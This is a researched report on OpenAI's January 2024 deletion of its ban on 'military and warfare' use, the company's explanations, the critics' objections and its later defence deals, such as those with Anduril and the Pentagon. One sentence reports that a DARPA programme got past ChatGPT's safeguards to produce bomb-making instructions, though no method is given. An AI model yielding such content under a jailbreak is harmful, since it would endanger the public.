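# OpenAI's January 2024 removal of its ban on military use, and the reactions to it

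## What the ban said and what replaced it in January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rewrote its rules on how customers may use its products. The old rules listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. The new rules dropped those words but still banned developing or using weapons. The news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI called the change a clarification, while critics saw a retreat from the company's stated values. The dispute became more important in 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

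### Whom the usage policies bind

OpenAI sells access to large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Most people use them through ChatGPT, but businesses and developers can also connect them to their own software through an API (application programming interface). The same model can draft a school essay or a military briefing, so OpenAI limits its use partly through written rules, which it calls usage policies.

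The usage policies bind customers by contract. OpenAI (2023) included them in its terms of use of 14 March, which a person accepts by using the service. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), in the version of 14 November, also incorporated the policies and barred business customers from breaking them or letting their own users do so. OpenAI could suspend or cut off a customer for "repeated or material violations", but the terms did not require it to.

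OpenAI also writes the policies and can change them on its own. The August version of its *Business terms* (2023) let the company update its terms by posting the new text on its website. It had to give 30 days' notice only if it judged that a change materially affected the customer's rights or obligations. The March terms of use promised users direct notice only when a change was materially adverse to them. Lifting a prohibition gives users more freedom, so that clause did not require OpenAI to notify them.

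OpenAI's ban was a rule for its users rather than a pledge that the company itself would never work for armies. An officer who planned an operation with ChatGPT would have broken an agreement with OpenAI, which could then decide whether to act. Readers could easily miss this distinction. In May 2023, The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* described the list of banned uses as business that OpenAI "will not pursue no matter how lucrative", although the page consisted of instructions to users.

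That reading still had some basis. A company that forbids every customer to use its product for war cannot consistently sell it to an army for that purpose without first changing the rule or granting an exception. The public could therefore learn something about OpenAI's business from the ban, for as long as OpenAI chose to keep it.

### When the ban entered the rules

The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists revisions back to February 2021. In the early years OpenAI reviewed developers' applications before they went live. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It turned to monitoring for violations instead. The written list of forbidden uses then mattered more, because OpenAI no longer reviewed applications before the public could use them. On 15 February 2023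 OpenAI merged its separate policies on use cases and on content into a single set, with "more specific guidance" on what it disallowed in industries it considered high risk.

The words "military and warfare" probably date from that merger, though the evidence is not quite conclusive. A copy of the February text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), includes the heading "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" but not the items under it. The earliest dated record of the words is an article The Intercept published on 8 May 2023, which quoted them from OpenAI's page. The changelog has no entry between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024, so if OpenAI logged every revision, the words were on the page by mid-February. The ban lasted at least eight months and probably just under eleven, though an earlier guideline may already have barred military use.

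### The two texts

Nobody disputes the policy's wording before or after the edit. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of both pages. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models behave in simulated war games, recorded the old list of banned uses in an appendix. Later research also reproduces the full new clause on harm, for example *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

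| Subject | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| General test | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Using the service "to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "Develop or use weapons", as an example of harm |
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | No mention |
| Computer security | "Generation of malware" | "Unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system" |
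| Government decisions | "High risk government decision-making" | Automated decisions in fields such as law enforcement and migration |

The old list largely banned whole fields of activity, including the military, whatever the task. The new clause bans uses that harm someone, and gives weapons, injury and the destruction of property as examples. In practice, the two texts differ mostly over harmless uses in the previously banned fields, such as running an army's payroll, which the old list prohibited and the new clause does not.

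The earlier weapons clause covered only the development of weapons, and their use came under "military and warfare". When OpenAI deleted those words, it added "use" to the weapons clause, which preserved part of the military ban. It also widened the general test from a high risk of physical harm to any harm. These additions support OpenAI's description of the edit as a restatement in broader terms, but they do not cover everything it removed, because much military work involves no weapon and injures nobody directly.

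The edit changed much else on the page. OpenAI divided its rules into universal policies and extra ones for particular services, such as the API and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. The news site OODA Loop noted that OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a marketplace for GPTs, on the same day. The Independent's article *ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* quoted OpenAI as writing that customers should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided that they obeyed the law and harmed no one.

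### How the change became public

OpenAI disclosed that it had rewritten the page, putting a new date on the policies and recording the revision in a changelog. It wrote there that the purpose was "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". In a separate notice, which The Independent quoted, it described the policies as "more readable". OpenAI did not mention armed forces, weapons or the removal of any prohibition in either place.

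A reader who relied on such descriptions could miss the deletion. A memo on the edit from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, does not mention the military. In the memo, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) described the new three-part structure and several new rules for builders, even a ban on profanity in the names of GPTs. Bai wrote that the universal rules integrated the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples.

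On Friday 12 January, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the old wording with the new and called the deletion an "unannounced redaction" within a major rewrite. Other outlets followed over the weekend. Business Insider's *OpenAI eases stance on the use of ChatGPT for military purposes* (2024) also described an "unannounced update". According to The Information's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the change had "mostly" gone unnoticed until The Intercept's report.

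On 16 January The Intercept added a statement that OpenAI had sent after publication. The statement mentioned national security work the company wanted to pursue, including security tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The article as first published had included OpenAI's explanation about readability but had not mentioned this work.

It is fair to call the deletion "quiet", but less fair to call the whole rewrite that. OpenAI announced that it had edited the page but did not announce the edit that people would care about most. By contrast, OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* listed the national security changes in the November 2026 revision before it took effect.

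### Five uses under both texts

The easiest way to see how much the edit permitted is to check specific uses against both versions of the policy. The judgments here are based only on the wording, and a few are debatable.

| Use | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement paperwork at a combat command | Barred | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in open-source software for DARPA | Unclear | Allowed |
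| Intelligence summaries for the military | Barred | Allowed for most material, unclear for intercepted communications |
| Detecting hostile drones | Barred | Unclear |
| Recommending targets | Barred | Barred |

Military paperwork, such as order forms, is the hardest case under the old text. The policy listed "military and warfare" under the heading on high risk of physical harm, so one could argue that the ban covered only military tasks that carry such a risk, and that order forms were allowed. The plainer reading is that OpenAI listed the whole field because it had already judged all of it to be high risk. The neighbouring item, "weapons development", supports this reading, because no one would take it to exempt designing a missile at a desk, even though that work injures nobody immediately.

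The new text clearly allowed the paperwork, since filling in a form neither harms anyone nor develops a weapon. Even an order for missiles might have been allowed, because the clause's verbs were "develop or use". In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) extended the clause to weapons "development, procurement, or use".

The old ban covered the DARPA work if military use depended on who the partner was, but probably not if it depended on what the work was for. DARPA is part of the Pentagon, but the open-source software in question also runs civilian industry and infrastructure. OpenAI told Engadget, in *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, that it was "not clear" whether the earlier wording covered the work. The new clause forbids only unauthorised breaches of security, so it does not prohibit examining published code in order to repair it.

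In March 2023, before the edit, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite images for US forces and policymakers, spoke of using something like ChatGPT to help human analysts. The Intercept judged that the old list prohibited this both as military use and as high-risk government decision-making. Under the new text, summarizing satellite reports breaks no rule, and The Information named helping analysts interpret data as something the military could now do. But OpenAI told Engadget that its policy still excluded "communications surveillance", which the company could have taken to include summarizing intercepted calls and messages.

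The old list banned drone detection as a military use. The new clause makes no exception for defence, so it covers shooting down a drone, which means using a weapon and destroying property, even when the drone is about to hit a barracks. It is unclear whether the clause also covers detecting the drone, because that depends on what counts as part of the weapon. The clause seems to cover a sensor that aims a gun directly but not an alarm that sends soldiers to a shelter. The text gives no guidance on the many possible systems in between.

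Recommending targets is the only use in the table that both versions bar, because choosing what to strike is a step in using a weapon to injure or destroy. The clause makes no exception for soldiers. OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that, for the listed purposes, it applied to "any use of our technology, including by the military". The wording seems to cover a model that only advises, because even if the officer who approves the strike is the one using the weapon, that officer is still using OpenAI's service to harm others. The separate rule on automated decisions would add little protection. An officer's approval could take the decision outside that rule, and the examples in the version for builders of GPTs, which *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* reproduces, include law enforcement and insurance but don't name the armed forces.

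The January 2024 edit therefore widened what OpenAI permitted, mainly for support work not directly involving weapons. The wording does not show why OpenAI made the change, since a company tidying its rules could have written the same text as one preparing to seek defence contracts. It also does not show how OpenAI enforced its rules. When The Intercept asked in May 2023 how OpenAI would apply the ban to the intelligence agency's plans, a spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further. People may also ignore a rule while it is in force. On 12 January 2024, two days after the ban ended, The Intercept reported finding custom ChatGPT bots that suggested US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up their paperwork.

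## OpenAI's explanation and the critics' objections

OpenAI's explanation of the January 2024 edit changed as reporters kept asking about it. At first the company discussed only the page's style. Within four days it was also discussing work with the Pentagon, and by October it was defending national security work as a way to uphold democratic values.

### From readability to democracy

Niko Felix, the OpenAI spokesperson who answered The Intercept's first questions, wrote that the company had wanted universal principles that were "both easy to remember and apply". He noted that ordinary people around the world were using its tools and could now also build GPTs. He cited "Don't harm others" as a broad but easily understood principle. He declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, and repeated the list of banned activities.

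By 14 January OpenAI had given a second explanation. A spokesperson told Engadget that some "national security use cases" fitted the company's mission, and that the edit was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Felix later emailed The Intercept much the same statement. In a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, a spokesperson said OpenAI also wanted to allow the military uses it agreed with. Deciding which uses to permit goes further than clarifying the rules.

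Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke about the change on 16 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she described it as part of a broader update to keep up with new uses of ChatGPT. She said OpenAI had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and many people thought this would rule out work they considered worthwhile. Her examples were the security tools for DARPA and early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans.

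Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a simpler reason the next day. Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024) reported that OpenAI allowed military use because it wanted to support the US government, though Altman said the company would have to "start slowly" on many things.

On 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote in a statement that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". It argued that countries that shared democratic values could use AI to protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent wars. It named logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as work it might support. Altman repeated the argument in 2025, when he told an audience at Vanderbilt University that "the U.S. and the democratic world" should build the future of AI (Vanderbilt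 University, 2025).

These reasons do not contradict one another, because they explain different decisions. OpenAI gave readability as its reason for rewriting the page, clarity as its reason for deleting the military ban, and democracy as its reason for wanting to do national security work. The October statement did not mention the deletion. The first answer is the problematic one, because The Intercept had asked about the military and Felix replied about readability when OpenAI already had a project with DARPA.

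### The case for clarification

OpenAI did not set out a formal argument, but its statements amount to one with three premises:

1. The words "military and warfare" left it unclear whether some useful work was allowed.
2. That work fits OpenAI's mission.
3. The weapons clause kept the limit that mattered.

Makanju's remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old rule was unclear. A blanket prohibition on military use would have covered work for a Pentagon agency, so OpenAI would have been lifting the ban, not explaining it as it said. Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, also wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that there was "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined the company in 2021. If she is right, OpenAI had some form of ban well before the earliest record of the words "military and warfare".

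The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a broad rule can still be unclear in borderline cases. Veterans have left the armed forces, so it is debatable whether a tool to prevent suicide among them counts as military. It is also debatable whether the DARPA project does. Makanju may have meant that the ban discouraged people from work it did not cover. The Washington Times (2024) similarly wrote that OpenAI rewrote the rules so that its Pentagon work could proceed "amid confusion" about whether the work broke them.

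That reading supports the premise for those two projects, but it does not explain why OpenAI deleted the whole phrase. The company could have clarified its own rule or added an exception for defensive security and health care. Deleting the ban also allowed paperwork and data analysis for armies, which the old wording had prohibited much more clearly.

Whether the work fits OpenAI's mission depends partly on the company's Charter, the 2018 document that sets out its principles. OpenAI states there that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter never mentions armed forces, weapons or war. The closest it comes is a commitment to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".

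A pacifist could read that commitment as ruling out all help to armies, while someone who thinks a strong democratic army prevents wars could read it as permitting or even favouring such help. Securing software used worldwide fits the mission on either view, but helping one country's forces fits only if everyone else benefits too. The October statement asserted this without argument when it called support for US and allied efforts "essential to our mission". The Charter does not mention democracies or governments, and it warns against "a competitive race" late in development that leaves no time for safety precautions.

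The weapons clause is the strongest part of OpenAI's case, since the edit made it broader and it applied to military users too. Still, it would last only as long as the company intended to keep it. Asked in April 2025 about helping the Pentagon develop a weapons platform, Altman replied, "I will never say never, because the world could get really weird," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025). He added that he did not expect to do so in the foreseeable future. The remark shows that OpenAI's chief executive did not regard the limit as permanent, though it is not evidence that the company planned such work in January 2024.

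### What the critics objected to

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies the anthropology of technology, doubted that a ban on weapons would keep OpenAI out of warfare, even if the company kept it. She told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product was not directly involved in developing a weapon, "narrowly defined". She called it "disingenuous" to help build systems for fighting wars while claiming not to be involved in weapons, because a weapon works only with the command and control systems around it. Semafor gave an example from Ukraine, where software analyses large amounts of data and quickly alerts artillery crews to Russian targets. The crews can then fire much faster, which makes their guns more deadly.

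OpenAI's best reply is that its new rule also barred finding targets, whether or not the software counts as a weapon. It could add that every supplier has to limit what it counts as part of a weapon, because otherwise even an army's word processors would qualify. This answers Suchman on targeting, but not on systems that fall between targeting software and word processors, such as a tool that plans fuel deliveries for an offensive. OpenAI could have said whether its rule allowed such systems, but Felix declined to.

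Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI had shifted its focus from safety to legality. She said the old policy plainly ruled out weapons development and war, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Because much of what armies do is lawful, she argued, obeying the law would not keep the technology out of war. She also argued that language models produce false information and reproduce biases, so their use in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties.

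Her point about legality is only partly right. The new policy banned developing weapons even where the law allows it, and its ban on injuring people would cover strikes that are lawful in war. But she was right that the policy no longer had a flat ban on military work that harms nobody directly.

The point about reliability is harder to answer. Khlaaf said that OpenAI knew the risks, and cited a paper she had written with its staff. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) assessed Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. They rated the chance of someone using Codex to help build a weapons system as improbable, because it could handle only small, tightly specified problems, but they rated the possible harm as catastrophic. They warned that the risk might grow as the model improved.

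That example concerns building weapons, which OpenAI still banned after the edit. Another part of the paper is closer to Khlaaf's worry about civilians. It lists false output that leads institutions into errors of judgement as a harm, and warns of people relying too heavily on a model for critical work. An intelligence summary that wrongly describes a school as a barracks could kill people even if its author had nothing to do with weapons. The Pentagon also had doubts. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles for AI.

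OpenAI's best answer to this is its review process. In the October statement, it said its product policy and national security teams formally assessed each proposed use. But it also said it had developed its framework for these partnerships "over the past several months", which suggests that it dropped the ban before it had the framework.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry, objected to the timing and the wording. She said that, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza, it was "a notable moment" to remove the words. She also said the policy's remaining language was "vague and raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement".

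OpenAI could reply that Myers West did not allege any use of its models in Gaza, that the old ban never defined "military", and that the company had not explained how it would enforce that ban either. The complaint about vagueness still holds, because a short ban is easier to apply than a general test of harm. An outsider can usually tell whether a customer is an army. The four values listed in the October statement (democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability) are too general to settle a case such as drone detection. Shoker, who often gave feedback on these policies inside OpenAI, thought that AI companies deliberately keep their public descriptions of military use vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders.

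### The case for drift

Critics who saw the edit as a drift away from OpenAI's values relied on some or all of these claims:

1. The ban expressed a value.
2. Removing it widened what OpenAI allowed.
3. OpenAI did not plainly tell its customers or the public.
4. Defence money was the likely motive.

OpenAI's executives largely conceded that the edit widened what the policy allowed. Makanju described an earlier prohibition, and Altman explained why the company had decided to permit military use. The complaint about disclosure is also well supported, since the notices about the rewrite did not mention the military. In the company's defence, it acknowledged the DARPA work within four days and Makanju discussed it openly at Davos, but only after The Intercept had found the deletion.

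It is less certain that the ban expressed a value. OpenAI had put it under a heading about high risk of physical harm, which suggests a judgement about danger, and such a judgement can reasonably change as products and safeguards improve. The claim is also weakened by the absence from the Charter of any founding promise about war, which some critics say OpenAI broke. Still, barring a whole profession from using a product seems like a moral position, and many readers understood the ban that way.

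The evidence that money motivated the change is circumstantial. The Information wrote that the narrower rule could let OpenAI into the "lucrative market of defense tech". Hicks said that the Pentagon had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI. Suchman and Myers West pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools. Later that year, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) cited a count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. The list did not name OpenAI as a contractor, though OpenAI could have been working through other firms.

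This evidence shows that OpenAI had an opportunity to make money, but it does not show why the company acted. A company that sincerely wanted to help its government would have had the same opportunity, and OpenAI may have had both motives. The argument that OpenAI drifted from its values does not depend on a commercial motive, because a company can also give up a value for patriotic reasons.

### Google drops its pledge

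A comparison with Google can help show whether the cause was specific to OpenAI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI. Google left the project and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons designed to hurt people and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those promises on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

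Google's justification for changing its AI principles was very similar to OpenAI's. In *Responsible AI*, Google wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". The criticism was similar too. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, cited a report that "vague language" had replaced the old commitments.

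Google gave up more than OpenAI had. Its pledge covered its own conduct, while OpenAI's ban was a rule for users. Google also dropped its promise about weapons, which OpenAI had kept in its rules. Google said it would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but that commitment allows legal weapons.

Unclear wording was probably not the main cause at OpenAI, since Google dropped a weapons pledge that was quite specific. Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain both decisions either, because OpenAI acted a year before the inauguration. Semafor attributed a wider change in Silicon Valley to tension with China, the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's efforts to win over start-ups. It also noted that Google had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from defence contracts since the 2018 protest. All of these pressures favoured military work, so the comparison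 with Google cannot show how much of the change was due to money.

Interviews with AI firms also suggest that opposition to military work had become weak. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found that no interviewee called the ethics of military AI an absolute "deal breaker" for their firm. People who agree to discuss Pentagon contracts may be friendlier to them than others in the industry. But even these interviewees distinguished technology with both civilian and military uses from technology made specifically for combat, a distinction similar to the one OpenAI made when it kept the weapons clause.

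## What OpenAI supplied to armed forces before and after the change

OpenAI was working with DARPA, a Pentagon agency, while it still banned military use. On 9 August 2023 DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. It said OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would help. The White House (2023) said the companies would lend their expertise and let competitors use their technology, and that prizes would total almost $20 million. Neither announcement mentioned payment to OpenAI.

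The competing teams used OpenAI's models in the challenge, so OpenAI could fairly argue that the military ban never covered this work. But that argument makes the January 2024 edit harder to explain, because Makanju defended the edit by citing the project, which OpenAI had publicly joined five months before changing the rule.

DARPA had also tested ChatGPT. In 2023, The Washington Times reported that one of the agency's programmes had got around the chatbot's safeguards and made it produce bomb-making instructions (The Washington Times, 2024). After the edit, the newspaper asked OpenAI whether DARPA had broken its rules. OpenAI said it had changed the policies to provide clarity and "thwart danger".

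### Enforcement before the edit

Under the old policy, OpenAI could deal with a violation without suspending the customer. If it discovered a forbidden use, OpenAI "may ask you to make necessary changes," according to the text The Intercept quoted in May 2023.

Several agencies were interested in the technology by early 2023. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, told a conference in March 2023 that there was "a lot of good there" in models like ChatGPT. A month earlier, the CIA's director of AI, Lakshmi Raman, had said her agency needed to explore such tools. Myers West of the AI Now Institute called OpenAI's refusal to tell The Intercept how it would enforce the ban an example of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

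Because OpenAI was silent, outsiders had no way to tell whether the ban had any effect on the armed forces. The silence does not show that OpenAI ignored violations, since the officials were describing plans and there may have been no violations.

### Access through Microsoft

Government agencies could also get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. On 7 June 2023, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI’s GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023) reported that Microsoft was opening GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, to users of Azure Government, its cloud computing service for federal, state and local governments and their partners. The service's customers included defence customers, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024).

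Microsoft also promoted military uses directly. *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, by the journalist Poulson, describes a presentation at Los Angeles Air Force Base on 17 October 2023 where a Microsoft specialist listed many Defense Department uses for the company's OpenAI service. Poulson concluded that Microsoft was pitching uses that violated OpenAI's ban about three months before OpenAI dropped it.

That conclusion may be too strong. An agency using Azure had a contract with Microsoft, not OpenAI, so whether the ban applied to it depended on Microsoft's terms and its agreement with OpenAI. A sales presentation also does not prove that anyone in the armed forces used the models. Still, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was offering the models to the Pentagon for work that OpenAI's public rules forbade. If the ban did not apply to those sales, it restricted much less than a reader of the policy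 would have assumed.

After the edit, Microsoft extended this access to classified work. DefenseScoop reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud for the Pentagon. The cloud was "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks), which would presumably make it hard for OpenAI to monitor how people used the model. By April 2025, Microsoft was authorised to run its OpenAI service at every US government classification level (Microsoft, 2025).

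Other companies also acted as intermediaries between OpenAI and the armed forces. Lazzaro reported that GPT-4 was central to an August 2024 partnership in which Microsoft and the data analysis company Palantir offered AI services to defence and intelligence agencies. OpenAI had also partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps the government buy technology from private companies.

### The main deals after the edit

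The table lists the main deals and compares them with both versions of the policy. The last two columns are judgments based on the wording and assume that OpenAI's rules applied to the buyer.

| Customer or partner | Date | Known value | Stated purpose | Old military ban | Weapons clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Africa Command, through Microsoft | September 2024 | Under $15 million for the whole cloud purchase | Analysing large amounts of data | Barred | Allowed, except for choosing targets |
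| Anduril | December 2024 | Undisclosed | Defence against drones | Barred | Doubtful |
| Pentagon's AI office (prototype agreement) | June 2025 | $200 million ceiling, about $2 million committed | Trial systems for "warfighting and enterprise domains" | Barred | Allowed for office work, unclear for warfighting |
| US Cyber Command | Active in March 2026 | $3.5 million | "AI platform training" | Barred | Allowed for the training itself |
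| GenAI.mil | Announced February 2026, live August 2026 | Unknown | Unclassified staff work | Barred | Mostly allowed |

### Africa Command

US Africa Command, which oversees American military operations across most of Africa, bought cloud services from Microsoft that included OpenAI's tools. The Intercept obtained a procurement document dated 30 September 2024 and called this the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI products by a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct US forces in the field. The exact price is withheld in the document, but the whole cloud purchase cost less than $15 million, so OpenAI's share could be quite small.

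Africa Command wrote that without Microsoft's AI tools it would struggle to extract "actionable insights from vast amounts of data", which could delay decisions and weaken its awareness of threats. It wrote this to justify buying from Microsoft without considering other suppliers, so it had a reason to exaggerate how much it needed the tools. The document is good evidence of a purchase and of an interest in data analysis, but it contains little about what staff would do with OpenAI's models.

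OpenAI said it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. This may well be true, but a ban on military use would have had little effect if an army could avoid it by buying the same model from a reseller. The document does not show whether staff used the models for anything the weapons clause forbids, such as choosing targets.

Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the purchase "extremely alarming" and repeated her objection about false output. The Intercept gave an earlier example of the harm bad information can do, a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that did not involve OpenAI's tools. Africa Command announced that the strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but a secret military investigation later found that it had killed at least three civilians, including a woman and her four-year-old daughter.

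### Drone defence with Anduril

The partnership with Anduril, an American arms maker, was the deal in the table most clearly connected to combat. On 4 December 2024 the two companies announced that they would work on defences against drones. In the announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they promised to improve systems that "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that this would involve training OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

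An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would become part of Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting military systems, and would help operators assess drones faster and stay "out of harm's way" (*Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, 2024). The Pentagon was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Defense One suggested that the deal might be connected to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for organising battlefield data, but did not establish a link.

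The old ban would have ruled this out. The weapons clause is harder to apply because, as with drone detection in general, it depends on what counts as part of the weapon. A model that recommends which drone to shoot down first would probably count, and training a model specifically for an air defence system could count as developing a weapon.

OpenAI's best defence is that the companies promised only to "explore" how models could organise urgent data and reduce the burden on operators, and a person might still make every decision to fire. But the companies also promised to improve the systems' ability to "respond", and few readers would expect a rule against developing or using weapons to permit that. The announcement describes a plan, so it does not show that Anduril ever gave soldiers a working product based on OpenAI's models.

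That week, The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees had objected in internal messages, asking how the company could prevent Anduril from using its technology against aircraft with people on board. Executives answered that the work was limited to defensive systems. The employees had some reason to worry. The announcement said the partnership would focus on unmanned aircraft, but it also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats facing US forces. The executives' answer also relied on a distinction between attack and defence that was not in the weapons clause.

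### The prototype agreement

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement to build trial AI systems. Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* quoted the Pentagon as saying that OpenAI would address national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work. OpenAI's own announcement (OpenAI, 2025) did not mention warfighting. It referred to "administrative operations" and gave three examples: health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchases, and cyber defence.

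Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI listed only the less controversial projects or if the Pentagon used broad language to keep its options open. An official from the Pentagon's AI office told Breaking Defense that the project would "prototype agentic workflows", in which AI systems carry out tasks with some independence (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). Such workflows could work equally well for filing expenses and for planning operations.

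The old ban would have barred the whole agreement, even if the Pentagon had wanted only the health care project. The weapons clause permits that project and probably most office work. OpenAI told Breaking Defense that every use had to follow its policies, "which prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". If so, the warfighting part of the agreement could not include developing or using weapons, but neither side explained which work that ruled out.

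The $200 million in many headlines was the contract's maximum value. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start, about 1% of that. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, still listed about $2.0 million committed as of 31 March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the listed maximum by one dollar.

US Cyber Command, which conducts the Pentagon's operations on computer networks, had paid OpenAI more. The journalist Poulson found a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training", which *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Poulson raised a possible conflict of interest but did not report that Nakasone had any part in the award. Cyber Command also took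 part in attacks on Iranian communications at the start of the war that began on 28 February 2026, but Poulson did not link OpenAI's training to them.

The known payments from the Pentagon are relevant to the claim that OpenAI changed its policy for money, because they were too small to have mattered much to the company's finances. The two awards together came to about $5.5 million. Even the full $200 million would have been only 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, which was running at about $10 billion in June 2025. These figures exclude sales through Microsoft, and OpenAI may have expected much larger contracts later.

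### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools. The platform had launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and had more than one million users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. ChatGPT would be available to all 3 million department personnel. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the deployment as the next phase of the company's national security work, building on the DARPA project and the prototype agreement.

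Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. The Pentagon wanted to use the technology for "all lawful uses", which would prevent OpenAI from imposing its own restrictions. Developing and using weapons is often lawful, so a contract that fully granted this request would have overridden the weapons clause. On 27 February, less than three weeks after the announcement, Altman announced another agreement with the Pentagon, this time covering classified networks (Fortune, 2026).

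The military version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that an OpenAI official had predicted a launch in early July. The Pentagon said the tool was for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff could enter sensitive but unclassified information, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026). It also included custom GPTs, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Some military personnel had apparently been using this kind of tool for paperwork in January 2024, and the Pentagon was now officially providing it.

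Most of this work is far from any use of force, but all of it would have conflicted with the plain reading of the old ban. The weapons clause allows nearly all of it. One exception is buying weapons, which OpenAI had added to the clause's prohibitions in October 2025. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that ChatGPT could help with contracting, and some of the Pentagon's contracts are for missiles. "Planning" is ambiguous and could mean anything from a training schedule to an air campaign. An air campaign is unlikely because the work is restricted to unclassified material, and armed forces normally classify their plans of attack.

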